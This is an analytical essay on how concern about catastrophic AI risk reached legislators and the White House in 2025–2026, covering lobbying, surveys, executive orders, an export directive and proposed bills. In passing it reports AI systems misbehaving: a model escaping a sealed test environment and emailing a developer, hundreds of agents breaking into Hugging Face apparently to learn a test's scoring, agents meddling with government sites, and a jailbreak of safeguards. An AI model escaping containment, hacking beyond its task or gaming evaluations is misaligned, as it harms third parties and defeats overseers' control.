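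Politicians can follow such a demonstration without technical knowledge, as Biden could when he was shown ChatGPT in 2023. But it shows only that people could misuse a model, which is easier to demonstrate in a committee room than a loss of control. A politician may leave wanting better safeguards against terrorists and still think rogue AI is science fiction. Nobody appears to have recorded the members' views before and after the briefing, so it is evidence that the organizers had access to members, but not that they changed anyone's mind.

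### Colleagues, committees and party leaders

Politicians notice what other politicians are willing to say in public. *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez's 2026 sequel to the earlier post, divides the British campaign into stages. The first few signatures were the hardest to get because nobody wanted to go first. From about 10 supporters to 40 or 50, support grew steadily with the number of briefings. After that, supporters introduced their colleagues, meetings became easier to arrange, and some politicians ControlAI had never contacted began to raise the subject themselves. This resembles the self-reinforcing process that Baumgartner and Jones describe.

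The totals only partly support this. Between May and December 2025 the campaign gained about 11 signatories a month. From December to May 2026 it gained about five a month, although García Martínez wrote midway through that period that the message was spreading "faster and faster". Perhaps the campaign had already reached the most receptive politicians. Supporters had also moved on to more demanding work, so signatures may have become a poorer measure of concern. The House of Lords debated superintelligence, and in March 2026 MPs from three parties proposed an amendment that would let a minister order data centres or AI systems to be shut down in an emergency.

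García Martínez also credits constituents, who used ControlAI's website to write to their MPs. The group's British subscribers sent more than 10,000 emails, but lgonza estimates that these directly produced only five to ten signatures. Most signatories seem to have joined through personal contact with briefers or other parliamentarians. Party affected the meetings less than García Martínez had expected, and less than a politician's seniority, training in computer science or earlier work on problems such as climate change.

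Committees give members a reason to hear one another's worries, which often differ. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Min, 2026) describes a House subcommittee roundtable in April 2026. One Democrat feared that federal workers were giving chatbots sensitive government data. One Republican asked about fake pornography, and another worried that an AI system with moral objections might refuse to let American forces use lethal force. The discussion turned to fears of destruction, but these members could easily have agreed that AI was alarming and still supported different bills. For example, the Republican concerned about the armed forces wanted AI that obeyed more readily.

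Some senators recruit colleagues themselves. IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* reports that in September 2026 Bernie Sanders, a left-wing independent, planned a bipartisan briefing on the "extraordinary dangers" of AI. Josh Hawley, a conservative Republican, sent OpenAI 16 questions about its agents' attack on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Attention from two senators so far apart politically can make the subject safer for members of both parties, who might otherwise suspect it is their opponents' cause.

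However, colleagues rarely control what becomes law. On 8 September 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to ban superintelligence in Britain. Three days later more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service, asked the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support it. The government replied that the bill was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Sobel had used a procedure that lets a backbencher make a short speech for a new law but does not oblige the government to give the bill time in Parliament.

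Friends of the Earth's 2005 climate campaign suggests how much more support may be necessary. It persuaded 412 MPs, 64 percent of the Commons, to sign a motion, and a climate bill appeared in the government's programme 18 months after the campaign began. About 7 percent of MPs have signed up to ControlAI's campaign. The comparison is inexact, because signing the motion required less of MPs and climate change was already a familiar issue, but party leaders can ignore 7 percent of the Commons far more easily than 64 percent.

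### Books, scenarios and the press

A few politicians have come across the idea in something they read. The best-known case is *AI 2027* (2025), by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors. It describes, largely month by month, how AI might take over AI research and quickly escape human control. In one ending, AI kills nearly everyone. In May 2025, Vice President JD Vance told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat that he had read *AI 2027*.

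Vance's reading shows that a scenario published online can reach the White House without a lobbyist or a briefing, but not that reading it changes policy. The administration he served in spent the rest of 2025 opposing state AI laws. A politician who finds a scenario plausible may conclude that America must win the race it describes.

In Britain, newspapers have mainly supported other channels. García Martínez took recent articles to meetings, and politicians often asked to keep them. A Times report about AI models that deceived their developers made a technical experiment seem relevant, and coverage in general was a sign that voters might be interested. The Guardian's report that the campaign had passed 100 supporters also showed other politicians that signing was no longer unusual.

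### What surveys of officials find

Few surveys ask policymakers about catastrophic risk, so the evidence on how far concern has spread is thin. García Martínez's estimate of what parliamentarians knew is an impression from meetings with those who accepted an invitation. *What Washington says about AGI*, the AI-scored review of Congress, measured public statements. *Governance at a Crossroads* (Carvão, Ancheva and colleagues, 2025) examined 150 AI bills from the Congress of 2023–2024 and drew on interviews with members of Congress, their staff and industry leaders. But it was looking for areas where legislators and companies could agree, and interviews of this kind cannot show how many members fear a catastrophe.

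The closest thing to a before-and-after measurement is *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, for which Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues surveyed local officials in 2022 and again in 2023, after ChatGPT's release. Officials expected AI to bring more surveillance, misinformation and political polarisation, and many felt too poorly informed to make decisions about it. Democrats supported regulation more strongly in both years, but by 2023 a majority of Republicans had come to support it too. Support for regulation therefore grew while officials' main worries remained far less severe than extinction. Local officials are also far removed from the committees that would write a frontier-model law.

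Experts express much greater alarm in surveys. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), 272 AI experts gave estimates over three rounds in late 2025, seeing one another's reasoning between rounds. On average, they put the chance of a catastrophe from AI with dangerous capabilities within five years at 21.5 percent if governments and companies took no new precautions. They held governments and regulators, along with the developers of general-purpose AI, most responsible for preventing such harm.

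Advocates can use this study to argue that politicians lag behind the experts. But the study counts a financial loss of $100 billion as a catastrophe, as well as a million deaths, so its figure is not the probability of mass death. Experts can also all be wrong, and the study presents its numbers as a summary of beliefs, not as measured frequencies.

### Do politicians act on evidence?

Unlike records of a campaign, randomised experiments compare politicians who received information with similar ones who did not. The most encouraging results come from Brazil, where *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports experiments with officials from 2,150 municipalities. In one experiment, mayors and other officials were willing to pay to learn the results of policy evaluations, and changed their beliefs after seeing the results. They valued large studies more than small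 ones. In another, the researchers told some mayors about evidence that reminder letters make people more likely to pay their taxes. This raised the probability that their municipalities would adopt such letters by 10 percentage points.

The result is important because the researchers measured what municipalities did, not just what mayors said. But reminder letters are close to an ideal case for getting policymakers to act on evidence. They cost little, researchers had already tested them, a mayor can order them alone, and they bring in money for the mayor's own budget. Rules for frontier AI lack almost all of these advantages. Nobody can run a controlled trial to test whether they prevent extinction. If the rules worked, voters would seldom reward politicians for a catastrophe that didn't happen, while the companies that bear the cost would notice it at once.

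Individual legislators also have little power to act. One British parliamentarian interrupted a briefing to ask, "Alright, but what can I do about it?" García Martínez learned to suggest practical steps early in a meeting. A single politician can put a question to a minister or sign an amendment, much as a mayor can send a reminder letter. The Brazilian experiment is therefore better evidence on whether briefings can lead to such small steps than on whether a parliament will pass a costly law.

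For *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?* (2023), Vivalt and Coville asked policymakers, practitioners and researchers, including attendees of World Bank and Inter-American Development Bank workshops, to predict the effect of a development programme, then showed them results from studies. Participants revised their estimates more after good news than after bad news, and gave too little weight to how precise the results were.

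If these habits extend to AI, they could have opposite effects. A warning of catastrophe is bad news, so officials may discount it. But a politician who hears that experts put the risk at 20 percent may ignore the uncertainty and treat the number like a measured accident rate. Both inferences go well beyond the experiments, which concerned the effects of aid programmes. Good news there meant that a programme had worked better than expected.

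An experiment supports ControlAI's emphasis on memorable explanations. Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting*, sent more than 7,300 US state legislators emails about AI policy on behalf of a think tank. Stories and expert information both led to more engagement with the material than a neutral message, and stories did as well as expertise. This is good evidence that an outsider's email can win attention, as ControlAI found in Britain. But if a story works as well as expert information, legislators' interest shows little about whether the underlying argument is sound. The experiment also did not test whether legislators who clicked on a link later voted differently.

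### Does one network narrow what officials hear?

Critics argue that many of these apparently separate channels lead back to the same people. In an academic version of this argument, *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues, 2024) traces AI safety to overlapping communities interested in effective altruism, existential risk and longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority. These communities recruit members through online forums and career advice, and produce knowledge through forecasts, prize competitions and safety research. Each activity supports the others. For example, a forecast may persuade someone to change careers and produce research that later forecasters cite. Members bring shared moral convictions and assumptions into the companies, universities and policy organisations they join.

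This account doesn't require anyone to conspire or lie. An official may hear from a congressional fellow, a think-tank analyst and a company's safety researcher, and take their agreement as independent confirmation when all three learned from the same forums. People who worry about biased software or workers' rights have less money behind them and may never get a meeting. ControlAI's record gives this account some support. Most of the witnesses Andrea names from the Canadian hearings belonged to ControlAI or to two other organisations that campaign on existential risk, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Future of Life Institute.

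In September 2026, as senators negotiated a safety bill, the criticism became part of a partisan fight. Crozier (2026), in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, accused organisations that warn about AI of relying on Anthropic's allies. Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, reports that the Trump administration attacked effective altruism for promoting AI "doom", and that critics said the attack distracted from growing public concern.

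Defenders' most basic answer is that a funder's motives do not make a claim false, and that others can check a safety test whoever paid for it. They can also point out that Hinton and Bengio built their reputations in mainstream computer science, long before most of these organisations existed. Officials also hear a lot from industry. In British technology ministers' disclosed meetings about AI between late 2024 and the end of 2025, lgonza counted nearly nine industry voices for every one from outside industry. The ratio does not measure opposition to safety rules, because the meetings covered all kinds of AI business and many companies warn about AI risk themselves. But it makes it hard to argue that the network controls what ministers hear.

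Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, give a different reason for experts to unite. They fear that officials will treat divided AI experts as just another set of interest groups. In the 1950s and 1960s, American scientists who opposed anti-missile defences agreed on concrete aims and built links with officials and Soviet colleagues, which helped prepare the way for the 1972 treaty limiting such defences. Nanotechnology researchers, by contrast, quarrelled in public in the early 2000s and missed a chance to win political support for responsible development. Stix and Maas therefore propose that people concerned with present harms and those concerned with distant ones agree on particular policies without settling their deeper differences.

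That proposal would answer part of the critique by involving more people, but it would not test whether the warnings are right. The scientists who opposed missile defences were effective because they agreed, but Ahmed and colleagues are suspicious of such agreement. A legislator can tell a sound consensus from agreement among like-minded people only by also hearing from experts who reject the argument, and ControlAI's briefings are designed to give one side. The British institute is better placed to help because its staff can publish results that contradict the campaigners as well as results that support them.

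## Can one new AI model change a government's policy?

ControlAI won over British parliamentarians slowly, mostly one at a time, but in Washington in the spring of 2026, a single AI model alarmed the vice president, the Treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve in little more than a week. The Trump administration had spent its first year dismantling Biden's AI safety policies, so its response is a good test of how far a new AI capability can move officials who did not want to regulate.

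### What alarmed the White House

On 7 April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it said could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. *When Models Are so Capable They Can't Be Released* (Forrest, 2026) adds that when testers asked the model to try to escape a sealed computing environment, it got out and emailed one of its developers. Anthropic withheld the model from the public because hackers could have used it against critical infrastructure. Through Project Glasswing, the company gave access to a small group of companies, including Apple, Amazon and JPMorgan Chase, so that they could repair important software before similar models spread.

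Anthropic had discussed the model's hacking abilities with some officials before the announcement. About a week before the announcement, Vice President Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent questioned the heads of the leading AI companies about security, according to Reuters' *Vance, Bessent questioned tech giants on AI security before Anthropic's Mythos release* (2026). *How Anthropic's Mythos threw the White House AI strategy into chaos* (Ramkumar, Schwartz and Andrews, 2026) describes what is apparently the same call. Vance, who had just been briefed at the White House, warned that such models could set off attacks on small-town banks, hospitals and water plants that local governments could not handle. Fourteen months earlier, at the Paris summit, he had dismissed "hand-wringing about safety".

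On the day of the announcement, Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell called the heads of the largest American banks to an urgent meeting at the Treasury. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026) cites people familiar with the meeting, who said Powell's presence signalled concern about the whole financial system, separate from the administration's feud with Anthropic. In that feud, the Pentagon had labelled the company a "supply chain risk" because it refused to let the armed forces use its models for all lawful purposes.

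Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, also met Anthropic's Dario Amodei on 17 April. By then the Treasury and other agencies wanted to use Mythos themselves. An official hostile to the company complained in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that Anthropic was successfully using a "cyber weapon to find friendly ears in the government".

The White House began to influence who could use Anthropic's Mythos before the administration had a written policy. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* recounts that the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to widen access from roughly 50 companies to 120. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was almost as capable as Mythos in tests by OpenAI and Britain's AI Security Institute, but the US government did not examine the expansion of OpenAI's access programme as closely, according to Kahn's *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive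 order* (2026).

### The order that Trump cancelled

The White House put Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, in charge of its response. His office began consulting the big developers in late April. TechCentral.ie's *Division in the White House after Trump scraps executive order on AI* (2026), citing Politico, says that his office's lawyer asked industry representatives to sign non-disclosure agreements and that the draft order skipped the usual review by other agencies.

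On 4 May the New York Times reported that the White House was considering a formal government review of new models. The next day the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Within days, CAISI staff were ordered to take the announcement offline, without explanation, according to Axios' *AI executive action stalled by infighting*.

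Then Kevin Hassett, who directed the White House's National Economic Council, compared the planned process to the Food and Drug Administration's approval of medicines. Wiles publicly contradicted him, as did David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had been the White House's AI chief until late March. Hassett soon said that nobody wanted "a giant new bureaucracy to approve AIs".

Officials also disagreed about who should do the testing, a dispute that The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself* calls a "knife fight". Commerce wanted to keep the work at CAISI, which already had agreements with developers. Intelligence agencies had the stronger claim when it came to secret information about cyberattacks, which CAISI's experts could not always see. Politico's sources described three camps on how strict the policy should be. Sacks wanted the lightest possible rules, Defense Secretary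 Pete Hegseth wanted tight restrictions to keep such models from China, and Wiles and Bessent wanted companies to voluntarily give the government an early look.

The draft that reached Trump followed Wiles and Bessent's approach. Most of it told agencies to strengthen their own defences. It also invited developers to give the government access to their most capable models up to 90 days before release. Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated support, and the White House invited company leaders to a signing ceremony on 21 May.

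The White House called off the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start, when some of the executives were already in the air. Sacks had attended briefings on the order that week and had reportedly said he would not oppose it. He then called Trump to warn that voluntary vetting would become licensing in practice, and that a later administration could easily make it compulsory. Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, whose companies build competing models, also spoke to Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning. Trump told reporters that America was ahead of China and he "didn't want to do anything to get in the way of that lead". Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) quotes a source as saying the main reason was that Trump "just hates regulation".

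Sacks's objection had some merit. Frazier and Rozenshtein, who wanted the order signed, concede in *AI Governance by Phone Call* (2026) that 90 days is a long wait when companies are racing, that the testers might not have the staff to keep up, and that a secret threshold could let officials favor certain companies. But they argue that cancelling the order would not keep the government out of companies' decisions, because officials would still seek access to models through back channels, on terms that changed from case to case.

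The order was revived within two weeks. Executives at several large AI firms told the White House that it could not put off a framework forever, because their models were becoming more powerful. Wiles, Bessent and Cairncross worked on the text, and Sacks joined the decisive meeting on 1 June by phone. Trump approved the order that night, according to WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*, and signed it the next day.

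### How the June order works

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), or Executive Order 14409, gave agencies 60 days to set up the following process:

1. Security agencies and the Treasury develop classified benchmarks, secret tests of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks, and set a threshold.
2. A developer may ask whether a model it is building meets the threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, after consulting other officials. A model that meets it becomes a "covered frontier model".
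3. The developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government together choose those partners, who receive early access so that they can protect critical infrastructure.

The 30 days end when the model is released to the trusted partners, so the public could wait longer, though news reports often describe them as a period before public release. The order sets no deadline for the NSA to decide whether a model qualifies. It contains no penalty for a developer who does not take part, and it expressly states that it does not authorise any mandatory licence or "preclearance".

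BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a lobbying firm's analysis, finds two notable changes from the May draft. The White House cut the access period from 90 days to 30, though some in industry had pushed for 14, and it added the commerce secretary to the officials the agencies must consult. The NSA still decides which models count. The law firm Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) stresses that this puts an intelligence agency, rather than a civilian regulator, in charge of designating models.

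The order also created a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, where companies and agencies could coordinate finding and fixing software flaws. Cyber agencies usually do this work. The Treasury probably leads it because of Bessent's personal role and the early fear for the banks.

On 5 June the White House followed the order with National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which made it policy to "accelerate the development and use of AI for national security applications". The administration wanted more time to prepare for dangerous models but also wanted to use them itself.

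### The withdrawal of Fable and Mythos

Anthropic released two new models on 9 June. Mythos 5 went to approved organisations. Fable 5, for general customers, had extra safeguards that passed risky questions to a weaker model. Anthropic had spent weeks testing those safeguards with the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a directive that barred every foreign national from both models, including those in the United States and the company's own foreign employees. A US official confirmed to Bloomberg that the directive came from the Commerce Department (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). Because Anthropic could not quickly tell which of its users were foreign, it shut off both models for everyone.

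The government published neither the directive nor its reasons. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way around the model's safeguards. The jailbreak essentially involved asking Fable to read a body of code and fix its flaws. Anthropic said the demonstration had turned up only minor, known vulnerabilities, which GPT-5.5 could also find. The company had an interest in playing the problem down, and outsiders could not check its account without the government's evidence. Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* reports that Amazon had flagged the jailbreak, and that the government and industry had no agreed measure of how serious a jailbreak must be to justify action.

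The government also did not name its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely basis. The act lets the Commerce Department tell a company by private letter that it needs a licence for an activity that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. Commerce had often sent such letters to chip companies about particular customers, many of them in China, but had never sent one that covered every foreigner in the world.

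According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog, the export rules may not fit. The Commerce Department has said that potential access to information is not the same as releasing it, and a model's answers do not exist until someone asks for them. A Biden-era rule would have put model weights on the list of controlled items, which might have given officials clearer authority, but Trump's Commerce Department withdrew it in May 2025.

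Anthropic restored both models on 1 July, 19 days after the directive. By then the government had intervened in another launch. On 26 June OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and wrote that the company had planned an open launch. OpenAI said such a process should not become "the long-term default", according to *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), an analysis by the risk consultancy RANE. The administration cleared the way for a broad release around 8 July.

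### Did the government create a licensing system?

Under a licensing system, a developer needs permission to release a model. The June order creates no such requirement, and another article in Just Security argues that it could not lawfully have created one without a statute. Several analysts nevertheless think the government now licenses frontier models in practice.

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, makes the fullest case for the claim in its title. It argues that after the action against Anthropic, every developer knew what might follow if it displeased the administration, so a request to delay a launch carried a threat. Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, concludes from the restrictions on GPT-5.6 that Anthropic was not a special case. Critics on the right agree.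 Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) describes the order as an involuntary approval system, as its author had predicted when Trump signed it. Adam Thierer, a libertarian, called the vetting "not voluntary at all" in R Street Institute's *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026).

The White House responded that it had neither approved nor disapproved OpenAI's release. It could also point out that OpenAI had chosen to limit access to its earlier cyber model, and that Altman later called the talks over GPT-5.6 "very productive". But OpenAI had planned an open launch and dropped it at the government's request, which is hard to reconcile with a purely voluntary system.

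"Licensing" is still misleading if it suggests that the companies knew the rules. The process the order called for did not yet exist in June, so neither company went through it. Anthropic had tested Fable's safeguards with the government for weeks before the launch, but this did not protect it. An ordinary licence has published criteria and usually a way to appeal, whereas these companies faced much of the burden of a licence without that certainty. According to the Center for American Progress, officials finished the framework in early August but kept it secret, so developers' rivals and customers could not see the terms.

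During these weeks, the government delayed or interrupted the release of leading models from two companies. Neither company went to court, so it is unknown whether the government could hold a model back for months against a developer who did.

### How much did policy really change?

At the time, Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) described a "sea change" that had made even committed deregulators accept exceptions. Officials' behaviour supports this. Wiles and Bessent had no history of campaigning on AI risk, but they kept working for a testing framework after Trump had rejected one. They got most of their text signed, and the government then went further than the signed order.

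Some officials may have been interested in AI security before they heard about Mythos. In Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models*, published in early May, one of two anonymous sources said that a security framework was already in the works before Mythos was released. That work could have started in the weeks when officials had heard about Mythos but the public had not. The framework would have had the Pentagon test models before federal, state and local governments used them. It would have set conditions for what the government bought, without giving it a say over what companies released to everyone else. The report makes it unlikely that policy started from nothing in April, but it does not show that the White House was planning to review models before public release.

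*New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order Reveals Accelerationists Still Rule*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the order changed very little, because the main developers had already agreed to let CAISI test their models and the order mostly extended that practice to more agencies. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) describes it as a way to "kick the can down the road". This is a fair account of the order Trump signed on 2 June, but it cannot explain why his administration forced a product off the market ten days later and then asked OpenAI to change its launch, since it needed to do neither if it only wanted to appear active.

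Frazier and Rozenshtein instead stress personalities, writing that policy depended on "whomever the president happened to talk to last". The events of 21 May fit this very well, since weeks of negotiation collapsed after a few calls. But if only the last caller mattered, the order should have stayed cancelled. Trump reversed himself within two weeks, with one substantial concession to the people who had persuaded him to cancel it. The choice of Anthropic as the first target also raised suspicions, and Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that officials were probably retaliating against a company they disliked. This is hard to rule out because the government hasn't given its reasons, but OpenAI had much better relations with the administration and had to change its plans too.

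The three readings therefore explain different parts of the sequence. Senior officials' fear of AI-enabled hacking lasted from April to July, even after a direct defeat. How they acted on it depended on phone calls, rivalries between departments and the legal powers available to them. They used an old export law in a new way and produced a voluntary framework, but no new binding law on AI.

Political conditions also made it easier for Mythos to affect policy. Sacks, the strongest opponent of regulation in the White House, had given up his post about a week before the announcement. Public hostility to AI was growing among Republicans, and shortly before the planned signing, Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon and more than 60 other supporters urged him in a letter to require tests of powerful models. The letter came more than a month after the first alarm, so it cannot have caused it, but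 it may have made it easier for Wiles and Bessent to keep going.

GPT-5.5 nearly matched Mythos soon afterwards, so another model might well have had the same effect a few weeks later. But Anthropic had also refused to sell its best product to the public, which made its warning harder to dismiss as advertising.

### Why did hacking succeed where earlier warnings had failed?

Trump's officials had mostly dismissed warnings about extinction as exaggeration or as a ploy by companies to burden their competitors, but they already understood the danger of cyberattacks. Bank regulators had for years required banks to hold capital against losses from hacking, so Bessent and Powell could treat Mythos as a larger version of a familiar problem. They also knew whom to call, and those people had systems to protect.

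The claims were also easier to check than warnings about loss of control, because government experts could see whether Mythos found real flaws in software. By early May, the NSA was using Mythos to look for vulnerabilities in Microsoft's products.

A limited remedy was also available. If defenders get a powerful model a month before attackers do, they can use that time to find and repair flaws. Nobody has proposed a comparably limited remedy for loss of control, where the usual suggestions are to slow or stop development. Early access also gave the government the first look it wanted at a valuable tool, which may be why agencies were so keen to join a scheme that could have looked like regulation.

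Finally, officials could worry about hacking and still believe that America had to beat China, whereas accepting earlier warnings had meant accepting that the race itself was dangerous. Even Sacks, who denied that Mythos was an existential threat, told Fox Business in May that Chinese and other models would have advanced hacking abilities in about six months, and that the country had to "harden our systems". Hegseth's camp demanded tighter restrictions because of the same rivalry.

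The resulting concern was narrow. The order's benchmarks measure only cyber capabilities, not biological weapons or loss of control. Mythos's escape from its sealed test environment was closer to what Hinton and Bengio warned about in 2023, but Vance, Bessent and Hassett spoke in April about hackers, banks and water plants.

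## Why did a researcher's resignation alarm Congress, and why did no law follow before the election?

In the spring of 2026, the White House feared what hackers might do with AI models. That July, AI agents broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills, though nobody had ordered the attack. METR, an independent evaluator, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 700 agents had joined the attack, mainly, it seemed, to learn how OpenAI would score the test. ABC News' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls* (2026) mentions other cases of companies' agents meddling with US government websites and healthcare data.

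A few members of Congress responded at once. On 23 July, House members unveiled a bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). In the same week Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, put forward the FRONTIER Act, a broad safety bill they had been drafting since before the break-in. Their June draft had given developers 15 days to report a serious incident, and the July bill gave them 72 hours. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, described the shorter deadline as "probably a good call" after the week's events.

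Both bills came from members who already worked on AI. The wider reaction came seven weeks later, and a resignation set it off.

### Coxon's warning

On Tuesday 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a little-known researcher who had spent four months at Anthropic, announced on X that he was leaving. He wrote that the people building AI believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", according to Solender's *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (2026). He gave up his shares in the company to speak. Reuters' *‘AI could kill all humans’* (2026) adds that he accused OpenAI and Anthropic of racing ahead irresponsibly. He also wanted a pause in development to keep "superhuman" systems from escaping control.

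The post spread quickly, and people who still worked at Anthropic backed it. Evan Hubinger, a scientist there, said Coxon was "correct" and wrote, "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". Another employee, Samuel Marks, wrote that this could happen within a few years. Their support made the warning harder to dismiss as a grievance, because speaking out could have put their jobs at risk.

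Solender reported that by Friday dozens of members of Congress had called for urgent action. Most were Democrats, with a handful of Republicans. Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session on AI. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, went on the television programme *The View* and pointed to a bill he was helping to write. Nathaniel Moran, also a Texas Republican, asked for "prudent policymaking" and said that "we need AI to flourish".

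Congress has 535 voting members, so even with a count as loose as "dozens", most apparently said nothing. Those who spoke asked for very different things, and Solender judged that lawmakers were still at the stage of "concepts of a plan". But Reuters found the reaction broader than after earlier warnings from OpenAI and Anthropic staff, because it included members who seldom argued forcefully about AI.

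### Why was the reaction larger than in 2024?

Much of what Coxon said was familiar. In May 2024 Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's work on controlling future systems, resigned and wrote that safety had taken second place to "shiny products". A month later 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which listed human extinction among the possible dangers. One signatory, Daniel Kokotajlo, had risked losing his OpenAI shares by refusing to sign away his right to criticise the company.

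Congress responded modestly. Five senators, none of them Republicans, wrote to OpenAI with questions. In September 2024, a subcommittee led by Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, heard testimony from former insiders. In 2025, Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a bill to protect AI whistleblowers. These steps mostly followed from the 2024 letter's request that companies let their employees speak. Senators could act on that request without deciding whether AI was likely to kill anyone.

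The incidents are the most obvious difference between 2024 and 2026. In 2024 a sceptical senator could say that no AI system had ever escaped its developer's control. Two years later Hawley and Blumenthal wrote to congressional leaders that "rogue AI agent swarms" had "removed lingering doubts" about what agents could do to the country's computer systems. Solender (2026) first reported the letter in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. An agent that breaks into a website is still far less dangerous than one that kills everybody, and Hawley and Blumenthal claimed only that the agents could "wreak havoc" on computer networks.

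The companies' stance had also changed. The OpenAI employees who signed the 2024 letter while still at the company did so anonymously, whereas Hubinger and Marks used their names. The day after Coxon's post, OpenAI said it was pushing for mandatory national safety requirements because AI might speed up its own development. The chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic then called for slower progress. A legislator who repeated Coxon's warning in September 2026 was therefore agreeing with what the industry's leaders were saying publicly.

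Party politics partly explains the imbalance between the parties. Democrats were in opposition eight weeks before an election, so they could blame Republicans for inaction without political risk. But 2024 was an election year too, and electoral advantage doesn't explain why Cruz and Luna joined in against their own president's wishes.

None of these explanations seems sufficient alone. The 2024 warnings led to letters and a hearing, but there had been no incident to back them up. After the July break-in, which came without a dramatic warning, a few specialists introduced bills. In September members had both a warning and an incident, along with a simple sentence they could repeat to voters. This is a reasonable reading of three episodes, but the same months also brought the alarm over Mythos, new bills and a campaign, and their effects can't be separated out.

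### What would the competing bills have required?

Members who wanted to act had at least five proposals to choose from. In the table, the information on the FRONTIER Act comes from the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), and the information on the Senate talks comes from Rozen's *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (2026). Most of the rest comes from Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) and Solender's two articles.

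| Proposal | Main duty on developers | Power to stop a model |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Obernolte and Trahan, House) | Publish safety plans, report incidents, pay for outside audits | Commerce Department, by temporary emergency order |
| Talks between Cruz, Amy Klobuchar and John Thune (Senate) | Design products to prevent catastrophic risks | Government could block a release, subject to the courts |
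| Hawley and Blumenthal bill (Senate) | Submit advanced AI to an Energy Department testing programme | Developers could not deploy a system outside the programme |
| Kill-switch bill (Ted Lieu and Moran, House) | Build in a switch that lets a person turn the model off | Homeland Security Department could order a shutdown |
| Pause (Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar) | Pause advanced AI and never build superintelligence | The law itself would forbid the work |

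The FRONTIER Act was the most detailed bill. It would cover any developer that had trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its requirements would increase with the developer's size. All of these developers would have to publish a report on each new model's capabilities and risks. Those with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to publish a safety framework and be audited yearly. The largest, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending, would have to retain a government-licensed outside verification body that could access their records at any time.

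If that body decided that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to tell the commerce secretary, who could suspend the model. A provisional order would lapse after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the secretary made a new finding. Developers could appeal, but ignoring an order could cost them up to $10 million a day for each violation. No other federal official could restrict a frontier model on these grounds, which might have prevented a repeat of the June directive against Anthropic.

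The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model materially contributes to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, in one incident. It lists three ways this could happen: the model helps with weapons, commits serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's or user's control. Coxon feared something close to the third.

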